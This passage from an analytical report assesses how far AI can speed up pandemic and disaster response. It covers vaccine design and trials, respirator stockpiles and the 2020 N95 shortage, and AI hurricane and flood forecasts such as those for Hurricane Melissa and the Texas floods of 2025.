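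Heeney said in the university's announcement that the team had made vaccine development "future proof", but his group's animal results give less reason for confidence. In guinea pigs, a low dose of an mRNA version produced no neutralising antibodies against XBB.1.5, a later Omicron variant, although a dose about five times as large did. Vishwanath and colleagues wrote that the antigen might need updating. The immunologist Neil Mabbott thinks a universal vaccine is still a few years away, according to ScienceAlert's *World's First AI‑Designed Vaccine Tested in Humans For The First Time* (2026).

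Delivery could also be a problem. The highest dose took six needle-free jets, spread over both arms, so a full course would take twelve. The university expects needle-free delivery to make mass vaccination faster and easier, but health workers would need a stronger vaccine or a different device to vaccinate large crowds quickly.

DIOSynVax's next priority is a flu vaccine that should last several seasons. According to Clinical Research News' *DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof of Concept* (2026), the company has finished the early animal work, and Heeney says manufacturing could begin in 2027 if it finds the money, with human trials to follow. The company's technology grew out of the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic, when researchers wanted one vaccine against several haemorrhagic fevers. That vaccine was still in development a decade later, when Bundibugyo virus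 was spreading in the DRC.

### Drafting trial protocols

A trial protocol sets out who may take part, what they receive and what the researchers measure. Researchers cannot start a trial until an ethics committee and usually a regulator have approved it. In late 2025 CEPI and PATH, a global health non-profit, began examining whether AI tools already on the market could help write protocols faster without making them worse. Wairimu, who worked on the project at PATH, describes it in *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (2026).

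The two organisations published a call for tools in December 2025 and received ten proposals after extending the deadline. In February 2026 a committee scored the proposals on technical performance, compliance with regulations, document quality, ease of use and readiness for real trials, including trials in poorer countries. Each shortlisted company then received the same outbreak scenario and had to produce a draft protocol, a consent form for volunteers and one other document.

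Reviewers found that some tools sped up early drafting, but experts still had to do substantial work to fill gaps. The tools also varied widely in maturity and supporting evidence. Wairimu gives no figure for the time saved. CEPI and PATH left that measurement to a controlled pilot, which they were still planning in July 2026.

The pilot will need to count the hours experts spend correcting drafts, because a draft produced in ten minutes saves no time if correcting it takes as long as writing it would have. It would also help to count the questions regulators send back, since one missing detail can lead to another round of review. Some of the proposed tools check whether a trial's documents agree. This may be more useful than fast drafting, because a contradiction between a protocol and its consent form can delay both.

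AI tools may not save much drafting time in an emergency. During the Ebola outbreak, scientists wrote one treatment protocol within two days by adapting older ones, while the vaccine trial waited months for a sponsor, money and approvals. The ethics committee approved the pEVAC-PS trial 12 days after the date on the first version of the protocol. AI tools would probably save more time on a trial of an unfamiliar product, which has no earlier protocol to adapt.

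### Predicting who is protected

AI could save more time by helping researchers find a correlate of protection than by designing the vaccine. A correlate of protection is an immune marker that can stand in for an efficacy trial. Having one would have saved about seven weeks for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, while designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Petronio (2026) notes in *Using artificial intelligence to accelerate vaccine development* that manufacturers later released new versions of COVID-19 boosters sooner because researchers had found that a simple antibody test reliably indicated protection.

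An immune marker is nearly essential for a vaccine like pEVAC-PS, because nobody can run an efficacy trial against bat viruses that have not yet infected anyone. Regulators would have to rely on immune markers and animal experiments to authorise the vaccine against those viruses before they infect people.

PATH is testing an "AI co-scientist", a system that searches the scientific literature and proposes hypotheses, on rotavirus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), where decades of studies may contain overlooked clues about which immune responses matter. Experts will review and test the immune markers it proposes. PATH is also examining whether the system can write the scientific case that a developer would submit to a regulator in support of a marker. Petronio reported no results when she described the work in April 2026.

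To confirm a marker, researchers need blood measurements from people the vaccine failed to protect, and a good vaccine leaves few such people. Moderna's first efficacy result included only five.

Deliberate infection can provide more data per volunteer. Andrew Pollard's group at Oxford uses data from healthy people whom researchers have safely exposed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium against which vaccines have failed in about 30 clinical trials. But Pollard says his algorithm needs larger datasets, according to CIDRAP News' *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*.

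Existing data are also hard to combine. Some funders won't share experimental results, and laboratories measure the same thing in different ways. The pEVAC-PS team, for example, used its own antibody test, so its results are hard to compare with those for other vaccines. Researchers can also measure the wrong thing. If the antibodies that pEVAC-PS produces work mainly by recruiting other immune defences, a marker based on neutralisation would underestimate the vaccine's protection.

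The opposite error, trusting a marker that does not predict protection, is more dangerous. People with high antibody levels may be healthier or less exposed to the virus, so a program could find a strong correlation between antibodies and less illness even if the antibodies do not protect anyone. A regulator that relied on such a marker might authorise a useless vaccine. The safeguard is to test the marker on several vaccines and groups of people, which requires stored blood, agreed laboratory tests and years of work before an outbreak.

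### AI in vaccine production

Vaccine manufacturers can use AI to keep each batch close to the best earlier ones. Sensors in a tank record conditions such as temperature and acidity, and a model trained on past batches predicts the yield and suggests adjustments. The model can also warn staff that a batch is going wrong while they can still save it. On the filling line, image-recognition software can look for cracked vials and stray particles. A new vaccine has few past batches to learn from, so models that predict yield should work best when the factory has already made other vaccines on the same platform.

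There seem to be few public measurements of how much time this saves. IFPMA estimates that quality control takes up to 70% of manufacturing time. As a rough guide, if it takes the full 70% and AI made everything else twice as fast, the total time would fall by only 15%. Faster quality tests could save more, but the manufacturer would have to prove to regulators that a new test catches the same faults as the old one.

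AI may be able to reduce the harm from slow flu vaccine production. Manufacturers need at least six months to make enough doses, so WHO must recommend strains long before the flu season, and the virus often changes in the meantime. VaxSeer, a machine-learning system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicts which strains will dominate and which vaccine would match them best. CIDRAP News reports that it did better than WHO's recommendations in a retrospective study covering ten years.

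That study compared predictions with past seasons, so it does not show how many illnesses a VaxSeer vaccine would have prevented. WHO says it is exploring such tools. VaxSeer was trained partly on 20 years of data gathered by 166 institutions in WHO's flu network, so it depends on people who collect and test samples.

### Claims of acceleration

Lbachir BenMohamed, an immunologist at the University of California, Irvine, and his team used machine learning to compare 15 million coronavirus sequences. They found that 10 of the virus's 29 proteins stay the same across the coronavirus family, and animal studies then narrowed the 10 to three. BenMohamed told CIDRAP News that the work took about four years and would have taken three times as long without AI.

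The comparison is his own estimate, and the 12 years look high. By IFPMA's figures, the work outside human trials takes three to ten years for an average vaccine, so four years is fast but within that range. A vaccine against a whole virus family may be harder to develop than average. His team had not yet begun human trials, and it plans to test a treatment for long COVID first.

Other researchers expect faster design to shift delays to the laboratory. Peter McCaffrey, who directs AI initiatives at the University of Texas Medical Branch, anticipates a "huge amplification of the bottleneck" in experiments, because somebody still has to make each protein and put it into a mouse. The foreword to IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) predicts that AI could significantly shorten development, but the report concludes that the 100-day target is not yet achievable in many areas.

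AI could save much more time by producing designs that succeed more often. Suppose a team tests candidates one at a time, each attempt takes six years (as long as pEVAC-PS took to reach its first published trial), and one in three succeeds. The team will need an average of three attempts, or 18 years. If better design raises the success rate to one in two, the average falls to two attempts, or 12 years, even though no step has become faster. Whether AI improves the odds this much is unknown. Duxin Sun, who directs an institute for AI drug discovery at the University of Michigan, is not convinced that it will, and expects AI mainly to help researchers drop bad candidates sooner.

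Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, is a comparison case from outside vaccines. The company Insilico Medicine discovered it with AI years before giving the first patient in its Phase 3 trial a dose on 9 September 2026. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. According to its announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which means late 2029 at the earliest. Lung scarring usually worsens over months or years, so researchers must follow patients for a long time to see whether a drug slows it. The COVID-19 vaccine trials finished much sooner because researchers could count enough infections within months.

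## Respirator stockpiles and production for an airborne threat

A good respirator protects its wearer against anything that spreads through the air, including a disease that nobody has identified yet, whereas vaccine developers have to know which pathogen they are targeting. For that reason *The Four Pillars*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts protective equipment among the few defences that should work even against engineered pathogens. The advice to wear a respirator is also simple, and American hospitals already knew it in early 2020, but they could not get enough respirators.

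### How a respirator protects its wearer

*Elastomeric Respirators for COVID-19* explains that a respirator fits tightly against the face, so nearly all the air has to go through the filter. Some air passes around the edges of a surgical mask because it fits loosely.

The usual disposable respirator in the United States is the N95. Its main filter layer is melt-blown polypropylene, which factories make by blowing the molten plastic into very fine fibres. Large particles hit the fibres because they are too heavy to curve around them with the air. The smallest particles jitter until they touch a fibre. Particles of about 0.3 micrometres are the hardest to catch, so manufacturers give the fibres an electric charge that attracts them. The "95" means the filter stops at least 95% of test particles of about this size.

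An elastomeric half-mask has a rubber or silicone facepiece that covers the nose and mouth and holds replaceable filters. The wearer can clean it and use it for months. Many models let breath out through an unfiltered valve, which makes them more comfortable but leaves other people unprotected if the wearer is infected.

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) tests and approves each model sold as an N95, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates those intended for medical use. Employers must also check that the respirator fits each worker. In one common test, the worker puts on the respirator and a hood, and the tester sprays something sweet or bitter into the hood. If the worker can taste it, air is leaking in around the edge, and the worker needs another size or model.

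### The shortage of 2020

The US government keeps emergency medical supplies in the Strategic National Stockpile, a network of warehouses. Wyoming Public Media (2020) describes it as a stopgap for states until other measures bring in more supplies. The stockpile's managers had not replaced its N95s since the 2009 flu pandemic, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). They had about $600 million a year and gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment.

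Imports then failed as well. China supplied over 70% of American imports of textile face masks in 2019, according to *COVID-19 and Domestic PPE Production and Distribution* (Cecire, 2020), a report for the US Congress. In early February 2020, the Chinese government took control of the production and distribution of medical supplies. 3M and Medicom said all the masks from their Chinese factories were going to meet demand in China.

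The February and September figures below come from Cecire, the March figure from the workplace-safety magazine OHS Canada, and the November figure from Wyoming Public Media. The 2021 forecast comes from Lopez's *Domestic N95 mask production expected to exceed 1 billion in 2021* (2020), and the 2022 figure from the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*.

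| Date | N95 respirators | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2020 | 300 million | What the stockpile needed, according to the health secretary |
| March 2020 | 3.5 billion | Estimated national need in a pandemic year |
| 1 September 2020 | 92.4 million | Federal deliveries so far |
| November 2020 | 142 million | Held in the stockpile |
| 2021 | over 1 billion | Expected US production in the year |
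| 2022 | 540 million | Held in the stockpile |

Biesecker (2020) reported in *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* that the stockpile was nearly out of N95s by 8 April 2020. States bid against one another for supplies, and New York's governor compared buying a ventilator to being on eBay with 50 other states (WPSU, 2020). Federal deliveries up to September covered less than 3% of the estimated annual need, although states and hospitals also bought their own. In August, states and local governments were still asking for 6 million N95s. Federal officials did not expect the medical supply to catch up with demand until January 2021, according to RAPS's *GAO highlights continued PPE shortages*.

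The 3.5 billion estimate assumed that health workers would use a new respirator for each patient, so one nurse might use a dozen a day. During the shortage, the US CDC told health workers to reuse respirators. Going from twelve a day to one cuts a nurse's need by 92%, and factories could not have raised production enough to make up the difference so quickly. But a disposable respirator fits less well each time someone puts it on, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that reuse often lets air leak in.

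Adding factory capacity took longer. On 6 May the Department of Defense signed a $126 million contract to add 26 million N95s a month from October. Together with other expansions, this was expected to bring US production to over a billion in 2021, or more than 83 million a month. The respirator lines also needed more melt-blown filter material, which is made on large specialised machines. In June and July, after ordering the respirators, the department signed contracts worth about $16 million to expand the supply of this material.

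Relaxing the certification rules brought in some goods sooner but also let in some poor respirators. On 3 April the FDA allowed imports of certain Chinese respirators that NIOSH had not approved. NIOSH then tested them, and the FDA withdrew permission for some models because they filtered poorly.

Cleaning used respirators was quicker to organise than making new ones. In April the government ordered 60 decontamination units for $413 million from the research institute Battelle, which delivered them all by June. Each could clean up to 80,000 N95s a day, so all 60 could clean up to 144 million a month, well above the monthly production expected for 2021. But hospitals still had to collect the respirators and send them in, and cleaning does not fix a respirator that has become loose.

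### What the Defense Production Act can speed up

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president powers over private industry for national defence, which includes preparing for emergencies. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and control how scarce goods are distributed. Title III lets it help companies expand with loans, purchase commitments or equipment for their factories. Title VII lets competing companies coordinate under supervision, with some protection from antitrust law.

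A priority order supplies one buyer sooner by making others wait longer. Suppose a factory makes 50 million respirators a month and the government places a priority order for 300 million. The government gets the factory's whole output for six months, and hospitals that had already ordered from it get nothing in that time. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats, that the government can use Title I only to demand what a company can already supply.

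Title III can add capacity, but a company that receives funding still has to wait for its machines and train operators. Its main benefit is that a manufacturer can order machines without worrying that demand will collapse before it recovers their cost. Congress gave the Department of Defense $1 billion for COVID-19-related purchases under the act, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act*. Cecire found that most of the Title III money went to defence companies outside the medical sector.

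By a White House count from August 2020, the government had used Title I of the Defense Production Act 19 times in the pandemic, but only three of those uses were for protective equipment. Many of the others were for ventilators. In April 2020 it also used the act to stop exports of scarce equipment without its permission. This may have kept more respirators in the country, but Cecire notes that the administration published no data on the effect.

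The dates of the May contract suggest how much time a more forceful use of the act could have saved. The health secretary told Congress on 25 February that the stockpile needed 300 million N95s. The government signed the contract 71 days later, and the extra respirators were due to start arriving in October, at least 148 days after the signing. The government had placed other orders in the meantime, so these 219 days do not describe the whole effort. But about two-thirds of the wait for these respirators came after the signing, when the act could do little.

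### RAND's calculations for extreme threats

A far deadlier airborne disease would also threaten the supply of food, water and electricity, because the people who provide them might fall ill or die. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study for the research organisation RAND, estimate what equipment the United States would need to keep these services going. They consider three scenarios:

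| Scenario | Threat | Main equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | A lethal airborne disease that spreads rapidly between people | 16 million reusable half-masks and 10 million portable air cleaners, or equivalent ways to clean the air |
| Silent | An airborne disease that infects much of the population before symptoms appear | The same, plus daily genetic sequencing of wastewater from ten airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers |
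| Saturating | An airborne pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment | Filtered, pressurised shelters and full-body suits, starting with prototypes |

The study assumes a near-worst pathogen and a near-best response. In each scenario the disease kills everyone it infects, although Patel and colleagues are not confident that such pathogens are biologically possible. The government recognises the threat at the first death and acts at once. Everyone except vital workers avoids contact outside their household, and no worker stays home out of fear. An effective vaccine is available to the whole population 130 days after the first death. The results therefore show whether the equipment could be enough if people and institutions behaved almost perfectly.

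Without better equipment, even this response fails in the fast scenario. Patel and colleagues start with one infected worker out of 16 million and assume infections double every 3.43 days, as COVID-19 cases did in China's Hubei province after the first strict lockdowns. After 23 doublings, or 79 days, half the workers have caught the disease. By the same arithmetic, only 1% have caught it by day 59. Respirators would have to reach most workers within about two months of the first infection. The factory expansion in 2020 took much longer than that.

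To work out how much protection the workers need, Patel and colleagues model a room in which infected people release pathogens at a steady rate while ventilation and filters remove them. Their requirement is

inward protection × outward protection × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000.

Inward protection is the factor by which a respirator reduces the pathogens its wearer breathes in, and outward protection is the factor by which it reduces those an infected wearer breathes out. One air change per hour removes or inactivates about 63% of the airborne pathogens in an hour.

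The figure of 100,000 is for a very exposed worker, such as a paramedic who spends 100 hours in rooms with one infected person for every 10 cubic metres. Each infected person releases 10,000 infectious particles an hour. With one air change an hour, the concentration levels off at 1,000 particles per cubic metre. The paramedic breathes about one cubic metre an hour, so without a respirator they would inhale 100,000 particles over the 100 hours. One particle is enough to cause infection, so exposure has to fall by a factor of 100,000.

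In a NIOSH laboratory study, some half-masks reduced the particles their wearers breathed in by a factor of about 200 on average. Patel and colleagues assume that a valveless model would reduce exhaled particles by the same factor. If everyone wore one, the combined reduction would be a factor of 40,000, and ventilation at 2.5 air changes an hour would provide the rest of the required reduction.

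About 10 million home-made air cleaners would be enough for the workplaces of the 16 million workers, assuming each worker has 100 square metres of floor under a 3-metre ceiling. The total volume would be 4.8 billion cubic metres, and changing that air 2.5 times an hour takes 12 billion cubic metres of clean air an hour. In one study, a home-made unit built from a box fan and filters delivered about 1,200 cubic metres an hour.

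This target still leaves the most exposed workers at considerable risk. Workers at the limit would inhale one particle on average, but by chance some would inhale none and others several. 63% of them would inhale at least one (1 − e^−1). Most vital workers would be less exposed.

### Equipping 16 million workers for six months

RAND's figures can also be used to compare reusable and disposable respirators. A vital worker doing five shifts a week for 26 weeks would use 130 N95s, at one per shift, or one reusable half-mask throughout.

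| | Disposable N95s | Reusable half-masks |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | 2.08 billion | 16 million |
| Purchase cost | $1.04 billion | $400 million over several years, or $800 million within one year |
| Storage life | about 5 years | 5–10 years for facepieces, 2–5 years for filters |
| Time to make | 25 months at the output expected for 2021 | about a year |

The N95 column is based on a price of 50 cents per mask and a typical storage life. A $25 half-mask is cheaper than N95s that cost more than 19 cents each, and the threshold for a $50 half-mask is 38 cents. These figures exclude the cost of storage and spare filters.

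The one-year timeline for half-masks is also an assumption. Patel and colleagues raise the price from $25 to $50 for a one-year purchase because manufacturers would need to expand quickly, but they do not show that manufacturers could finish in time. The 25-month timeline for N95s depends on nobody else buying any.

Making all the N95s within six months would require producing about 347 million a month, 264 million more than the monthly output expected for 2021. At the rate the government paid in May 2020, the additional capacity would cost about $1.3 billion, more than the respirators themselves. The first new production line would probably start about five months after the order. In RAND's fast scenario, half the workers would have caught the disease well before then.

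A stockpile avoids most of this wait. The 540 million N95s in the 2022 stockpile would have supplied 16 million workers for 34 shifts, or almost seven weeks. But the Federation of American Scientists counts about 50 million essential workers, who would have used up the same stock in about ten days. Half-masks for all 50 million would cost $1.25 billion at $25 each.

Replacing the N95s as they expire would cost about $208 million a year. Replacing the half-masks would cost $40 million to $80 million a year, plus the cost of new filters every two to five years. The air cleaners in RAND's plan would add a one-off cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

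### What AI could add

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much time AI has saved in supplying respirators, so its possible contribution has to be estimated from the 2020 record.

AI could help decide where to send scarce stock. In March 2020 federal officials first divided the stockpile's remaining protective equipment by population, and later gave more weight to areas with high infection rates. A team then used hospital and supply data to pick priority areas. A better model might have sent more respirators to the hospitals that needed them most. But even if perfect allocation had doubled the usefulness of the 92.4 million N95s delivered by September, the gain would have equalled only about five weeks of the production expected for 2021.

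Finding unused goods may be more valuable. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) puts mobilising unused private-sector equipment first among five measures for an unprepared country. Builders and factories own respirators, for instance, and AI could search inventories for them within hours if the inventories were accessible. Cecire reports that the US government generally does not record how many of a specific item American factories make. In 2020 it depended partly on data that six large distributors agreed to share.

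Patel and colleagues recommend apps that help workers choose the respirator most likely to fit them. Image-recognition software could plausibly do this from a photograph of the face, though testers would still have to check the result. RAND proposes buying enough equipment to fit-test all 16 million workers within a week. If each test takes 15 minutes, that requires about 70,000 test stations running eight hours a day for seven days. An app that reduced failed first attempts would save some of this work.

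AI could also help design factories or find substitutes for scarce parts. The most useful substitutes would probably be ones people can make from goods already in shops, like the box-fan air cleaner. Patel and colleagues also suggest adding rubber seals to stockpiled N95s to make them reusable. AI could quickly draft designs and instructions for this. Someone would still have to test whether the modified respirators seal properly, because untested respirators may not work, as NIOSH found with some Chinese imports.

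Faster paperwork and supplier searches could have saved at most 71 days on the factory expansion of May 2020, which is the time that passed before the contract was signed. The realistic saving is smaller, because Congress did not approve the main emergency funding until 27 March, 40 days before the signing. AI could have shortened the five months after the signing only by helping engineers obtain and install machines sooner, for example by finding idle equipment.

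### Stocks that expire, sit unused or do not fit

Critics of stockpiles can point to 2020, when the federal stockpile and other stores held millions of expired N95s. POGO's *Mask Confusion* describes ambiguous official statements about whether health workers could use them. Many states have since begun discarding the equipment they bought in 2020. A respirator's filter may still work after its expiry date, but its straps and seals may weaken with age. Regular testing could show which old stock is still safe, and hospitals could use the oldest respirators first and replace them with new ones.

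That only works for as many respirators as hospitals normally use. A reserve for a severe pandemic would be far larger, and most of it would expire in its boxes. Reusable half-masks reduce the problem because each replaces many disposables. In 2018 the US National Academies found them effective for both everyday health care and a sudden rush of patients (Infection Control Today, *Reusable Respirators are an Effective Option for Protecting Healthcare Personnel*, 2018). Staff who wear them every day would already be trained and fitted when an emergency begins, but hospitals would first have to solve problems with storage, disinfection, maintenance and comfort.

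Comfort also affects safety, because people take off uncomfortable respirators. If a worker's half-mask has a protection factor of 200 but the worker removes it for 5% of an eight-hour shift, or 24 minutes, they inhale 0.95/200 + 0.05, or about 5.5%, of what an unprotected person would. The effective protection factor is then only 18. If infected colleagues also have an effective factor of only 18, RAND's requirement rises from 2.5 air changes an hour to about 300, which portable air cleaners could not realistically provide.

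This calculation weakens the case for RAND's fast-scenario plan, a plan that depends on workers never removing their respirators indoors. It is a weaker objection to stockpiling for less extreme diseases, because if infected people released a hundredth as many particles, the same badly worn half-masks and three air changes an hour would meet the requirement.

Better products might also help. *Innovating Respirators*, a 2024 preprint, argues that no existing respirator combines high protection, comfort, ease of use, a universal fit and an affordable price, although developers have made prototypes. Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about fit, citing a study in which most wearers got a good fit on the first attempt with some half-masks.

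### Purchases and proposals since the pandemic

The US stockpile began a pilot programme in 2021 to buy and distribute half-masks with filtered exhalation. In 2025 Patel and colleagues knew of no large-scale programme to stockpile valveless models, and public information did not show whether the stockpile still held any half-masks. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* offers a partial explanation: the federal body that plans medical countermeasures has spent most of its budget on drugs and vaccines, and its process is poorly suited to buying respirators or air filters.

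In August 2026 Sherwood-Randall and colleagues proposed paying companies to reserve part of their capacity for biological emergencies. They modelled the idea on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines have promised aircraft to the US military since 1951 in return for regular government business. Their plan covers laboratories, computing, product development and the manufacture of medicines and vaccines, but not respirator factories. A similar contract could pay a respirator company to keep spare production lines and a store of filter material, which would avoid some of the delays of 2020. In a fast outbreak, workers would still need finished respirators for the first weeks, until the extra lines could produce enough.

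## What AI forecasts of storms and floods let people do

Weather has the most evidence on AI advice because forecasters can check every prediction within days. There were too few AI warnings in the 2026 Ebola outbreak to measure their accuracy, but researchers have compared AI hurricane models with older ones over whole seasons. The AI models now give several more hours of reliable notice and sometimes about a day. How much that helps depends on what people can move, close or evacuate in that time.

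### How AI models work and how accurate they are

A physics-based weather model starts with the current state of the atmosphere, as measured by satellites, aircraft and weather stations. It then solves equations for how the air will move and change, which takes a supercomputer. An AI model starts from similar measurements, but instead of solving the equations, it applies what it learned from decades of global weather records about how pressure, wind and temperature tend to develop.

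Once trained, an AI model runs much faster than a physics-based one. This speed may soon let forecasters run thousands of versions of a forecast to see the range of possible outcomes, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), where Hogsett works, first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025. Its forecasters combine them with physics-based models because the two kinds tend to make different errors.

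*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted and actual storm positions for the 2025 Atlantic season. The table shows the average forecast errors, converted to kilometres.

| Hours ahead | NHC official forecast | Google DeepMind (AI) | European model (physics) | US global model (physics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 58 | 49 | 70 | 85 |
| 48 | 91 | 77 | 121 | 146 |
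| 72 | 151 | 123 | 190 | 238 |
| 96 | 211 | 207 | 234 | 410 |
| 120 | 312 | 321 | 323 | 671 |

Based on interpolation between these published errors, DeepMind's 71-hour forecast was about as accurate as the European model's 48-hour forecast, a gain of 23 hours. The gain over the official forecast, which already drew on DeepMind, was about 10 hours. DeepMind was no better than either at five days ahead. It was also no better than the NHC at predicting a storm's strength three days ahead, with both wrong by an average of 27 km/h.

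One season is a small sample, with only 59 forecasts in the five-day comparison. But DeepMind did well again in 2026, with the smallest track errors of any publicly available forecast in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Most of the long-term progress came before these models. The NHC's errors for one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades.

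The best-known test of AI forecasts for river floods is Google's. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reported that the company's AI model predicted extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global physics-based system estimated them on the day they occurred. The test covered rivers that rise over days. Flash floods are harder to predict because they depend on exactly where a storm drops its rain.

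### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa hit western Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of about 295 km/h, among the strongest ever recorded in an Atlantic hurricane at landfall. It was hard to forecast because the winds steering it were weak and the models disagreed. The US global model kept predicting a turn out to sea, and its five-day track error averaged more than 800 km, according to Gizmodo. Hogsett says the AI models identified the likely track and strength "very early", though he gives no date. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* ranks DeepMind's model first among individual models for Melissa's track.

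The official forecasts were also very good. The forecast dates come from Reinhart, and most of the preparation dates come from the Pan American Health Organization's *Hurricane Melissa Situation Report #1* (2025).

| Days before landfall | Forecast or warning | What people in Jamaica did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | NHC issues its first forecast for the storm | Disaster agency activates its response plan |
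| 5 | Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica | Hospitals stop non-urgent care |
| 4 | Major hurricane over western Jamaica, with the track only 20 km off | Government declares the whole island threatened; health centres close; first shelter opens |
| 3 | Category 5 at landfall | National emergency centre opens; airports begin to close |
| 2 | NHC tells Jamaicans to "seek shelter now" | Government orders people out of seven areas |
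| 1 | Category 5 hurricane approaching | 972 people are in 76 shelters |

AI's share of this success is hard to isolate. In one forecast discussion, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) described its official track as a blend of DeepMind's forecast and several combinations of other models. If, without AI, the NHC had been only as accurate as the European model, the season's average errors suggest that Jamaica would have lost perhaps 7 to 14 hours of reliable notice in the final two days. It would have lost little five days out, when the hospitals began to act. AI may have helped most by giving forecasters a reason to disbelieve the US model.

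Most people moved late. On the morning of landfall, just over 6,000 people were in shelters, including only 289 in St Elizabeth, a parish of about 150,000 that officials expected to be worst hit (Jamaica Observer, 2025). People there were still calling to ask for transport. Landslips and blocked roads were already making travel harder (Jamaica Gleaner, *Almost 6,000 Jamaicans now in shelters*, 2025). By that evening, almost 15,000 people were in shelters (Jamaica Gleaner, *Almost 15,000 Jamaicans in emergency shelters arising from Melissa*, 2025). The government had expected the storm to displace more than 50,000.

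Some people had reasons to stay that a better forecast would not have changed. The *Mandatory Evacuation Order for Specified Vulnerable Communities* (2025), from Jamaica's Office of the Prime Minister, covered seven areas, including Port Royal. ARY News' *Fear of mass destruction in Jamaica as Hurricane Melissa churns in* reports that a plumber there told AFP he wouldn't leave, partly because of bad experiences in government shelters.

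The seven areas were all in Kingston and three other parishes east of the predicted track. None was in Westmoreland, where the storm came ashore, or in neighbouring St Elizabeth. This choice may have been reasonable, since several of the areas are low-lying coastal settlements and the strongest onshore winds blow east of a storm's centre. Officials had also evacuated 17 communities by the night before landfall, according to PAHO's *Situation Report #2* (2025). But the choice shows that planners still have to turn a storm track into a list of streets, buses and shelters. AI could probably help by combining the forecast with flood-risk maps and data on who has no car.

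Hospitals could use the notice to discharge patients, clear drains and stack sandbags, but they had too little time for larger repairs. The day before landfall, PAHO listed generator problems at 15 health facilities in two regions, and several needed new generators. The hospital in Black River, in St Elizabeth, had enough fuel for four days, while the one in Mandeville had enough for 40. A lorry can deliver diesel within a five-day warning if the roads are open, but buying and installing a generator usually takes much longer.

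Paperwork also took up some of the warning time. The health ministry formally asked PAHO for help on 27 October, four days after the forecast of a Category 4 hurricane. Software could have drafted the request and a list of likely needs on the first day. But the airports began closing on 25 October, so supplies from abroad would have had to arrive within about two days of the forecast.

### Damage and delays after the storm

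No forecast could have saved most of the buildings. A week's notice is enough to board up windows and move vehicles, but strengthening a roof or moving a hospital takes months or years. At least 120,000 buildings lost their roofs, according to the United Nations. The World Bank (2025) put the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41% of Jamaica's annual output. The Jamaica Observer (2026) reported a later estimate of $12.2 billion, which also includes lost income and extra costs.

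Reinhart's preliminary figures list 45 deaths in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti. The storm's centre stayed far from Haiti, but its outer rain bands caused floods and landslides there, so an accurate forecast of its track was not enough to show where people would die.

Cuban authorities moved nearly 700,000 people before Melissa arrived the next day, according to *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa hits Jamaica and Caribbean islands*, by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). WMO reported no deaths in Cuba at the time, but Reinhart later listed one. Cuba evacuated more than 40 times as many people as Jamaica had in shelters on the evening of landfall. This comparison favours Cuba somewhat, because the storm had weakened to Category 3 by the time it got there, and because many Cuban evacuees usually stay with relatives, while the Jamaican figure counts only people in shelters. Still, both countries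 had good forecasts, and Cuba was far better practised at moving people.

Aid was also slow to reach people after the storm, for reasons that had little to do with forecasting. *ODPEM flagged for low utilisation of donated hurricane relief funds* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) describes an audit that found Jamaica's disaster agency, ODPEM, had spent only 1.8% of the 1.44 billion Jamaican dollars that donors had given for Melissa's victims by 23 February 2026, 118 days after landfall. ODPEM (2026) accepted that it needed better procurement and record-keeping, and said it had been working in unprecedented conditions.

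### The Texas floods of July 2025

In Texas, the flood warning went out early enough to save many lives but did not reach enough people. The Guadalupe River rose about eight metres in 45 minutes before dawn on 4 July 2025. Floods across central Texas killed more than 130 people, including 27 campers and counsellors at a girls' summer camp.

The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon. At 1:14 a.m. it issued a flash flood warning for Kerr County, where most of the deaths occurred, and at 4:03 a.m. it declared a flash flood emergency. At a state legislative hearing that month, the county's emergency coordinator testified that he had been ill and had slept until 5:30 a.m. The sheriff said he first heard of the emergency at about 4:20 a.m., and the county's chief executive was out of town.

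Many people in danger were also asleep, and children at the camp had no phones. The county had no flood sirens along the river. Several years earlier it had applied for a grant of about $1 million for a warning system but had not received it. In September 2025 the state passed laws to put sirens in flood-prone areas and make camps prepare evacuation plans.

A better forecast could still have helped. The afternoon watch warned of up to about 18 cm of rain in isolated places, and some received considerably more. If an AI model had predicted by evening that the upper Guadalupe was in serious danger, camp staff could have moved the children uphill in daylight. Moving them would have taken no supplies, only a reason to act and someone awake to receive the warning. During the night, a siren or a phone call to each camp would probably have saved more lives than a better forecast.

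### When to act on an uncertain forecast

Forecasters usually give a probability, so people have to decide how high it must be before they act. A simple rule compares two amounts. Acting costs C, whether or not the hazard arrives. If it does arrive, acting avoids a loss of L. With a probability p, the expected saving from acting is p × L, so acting pays when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

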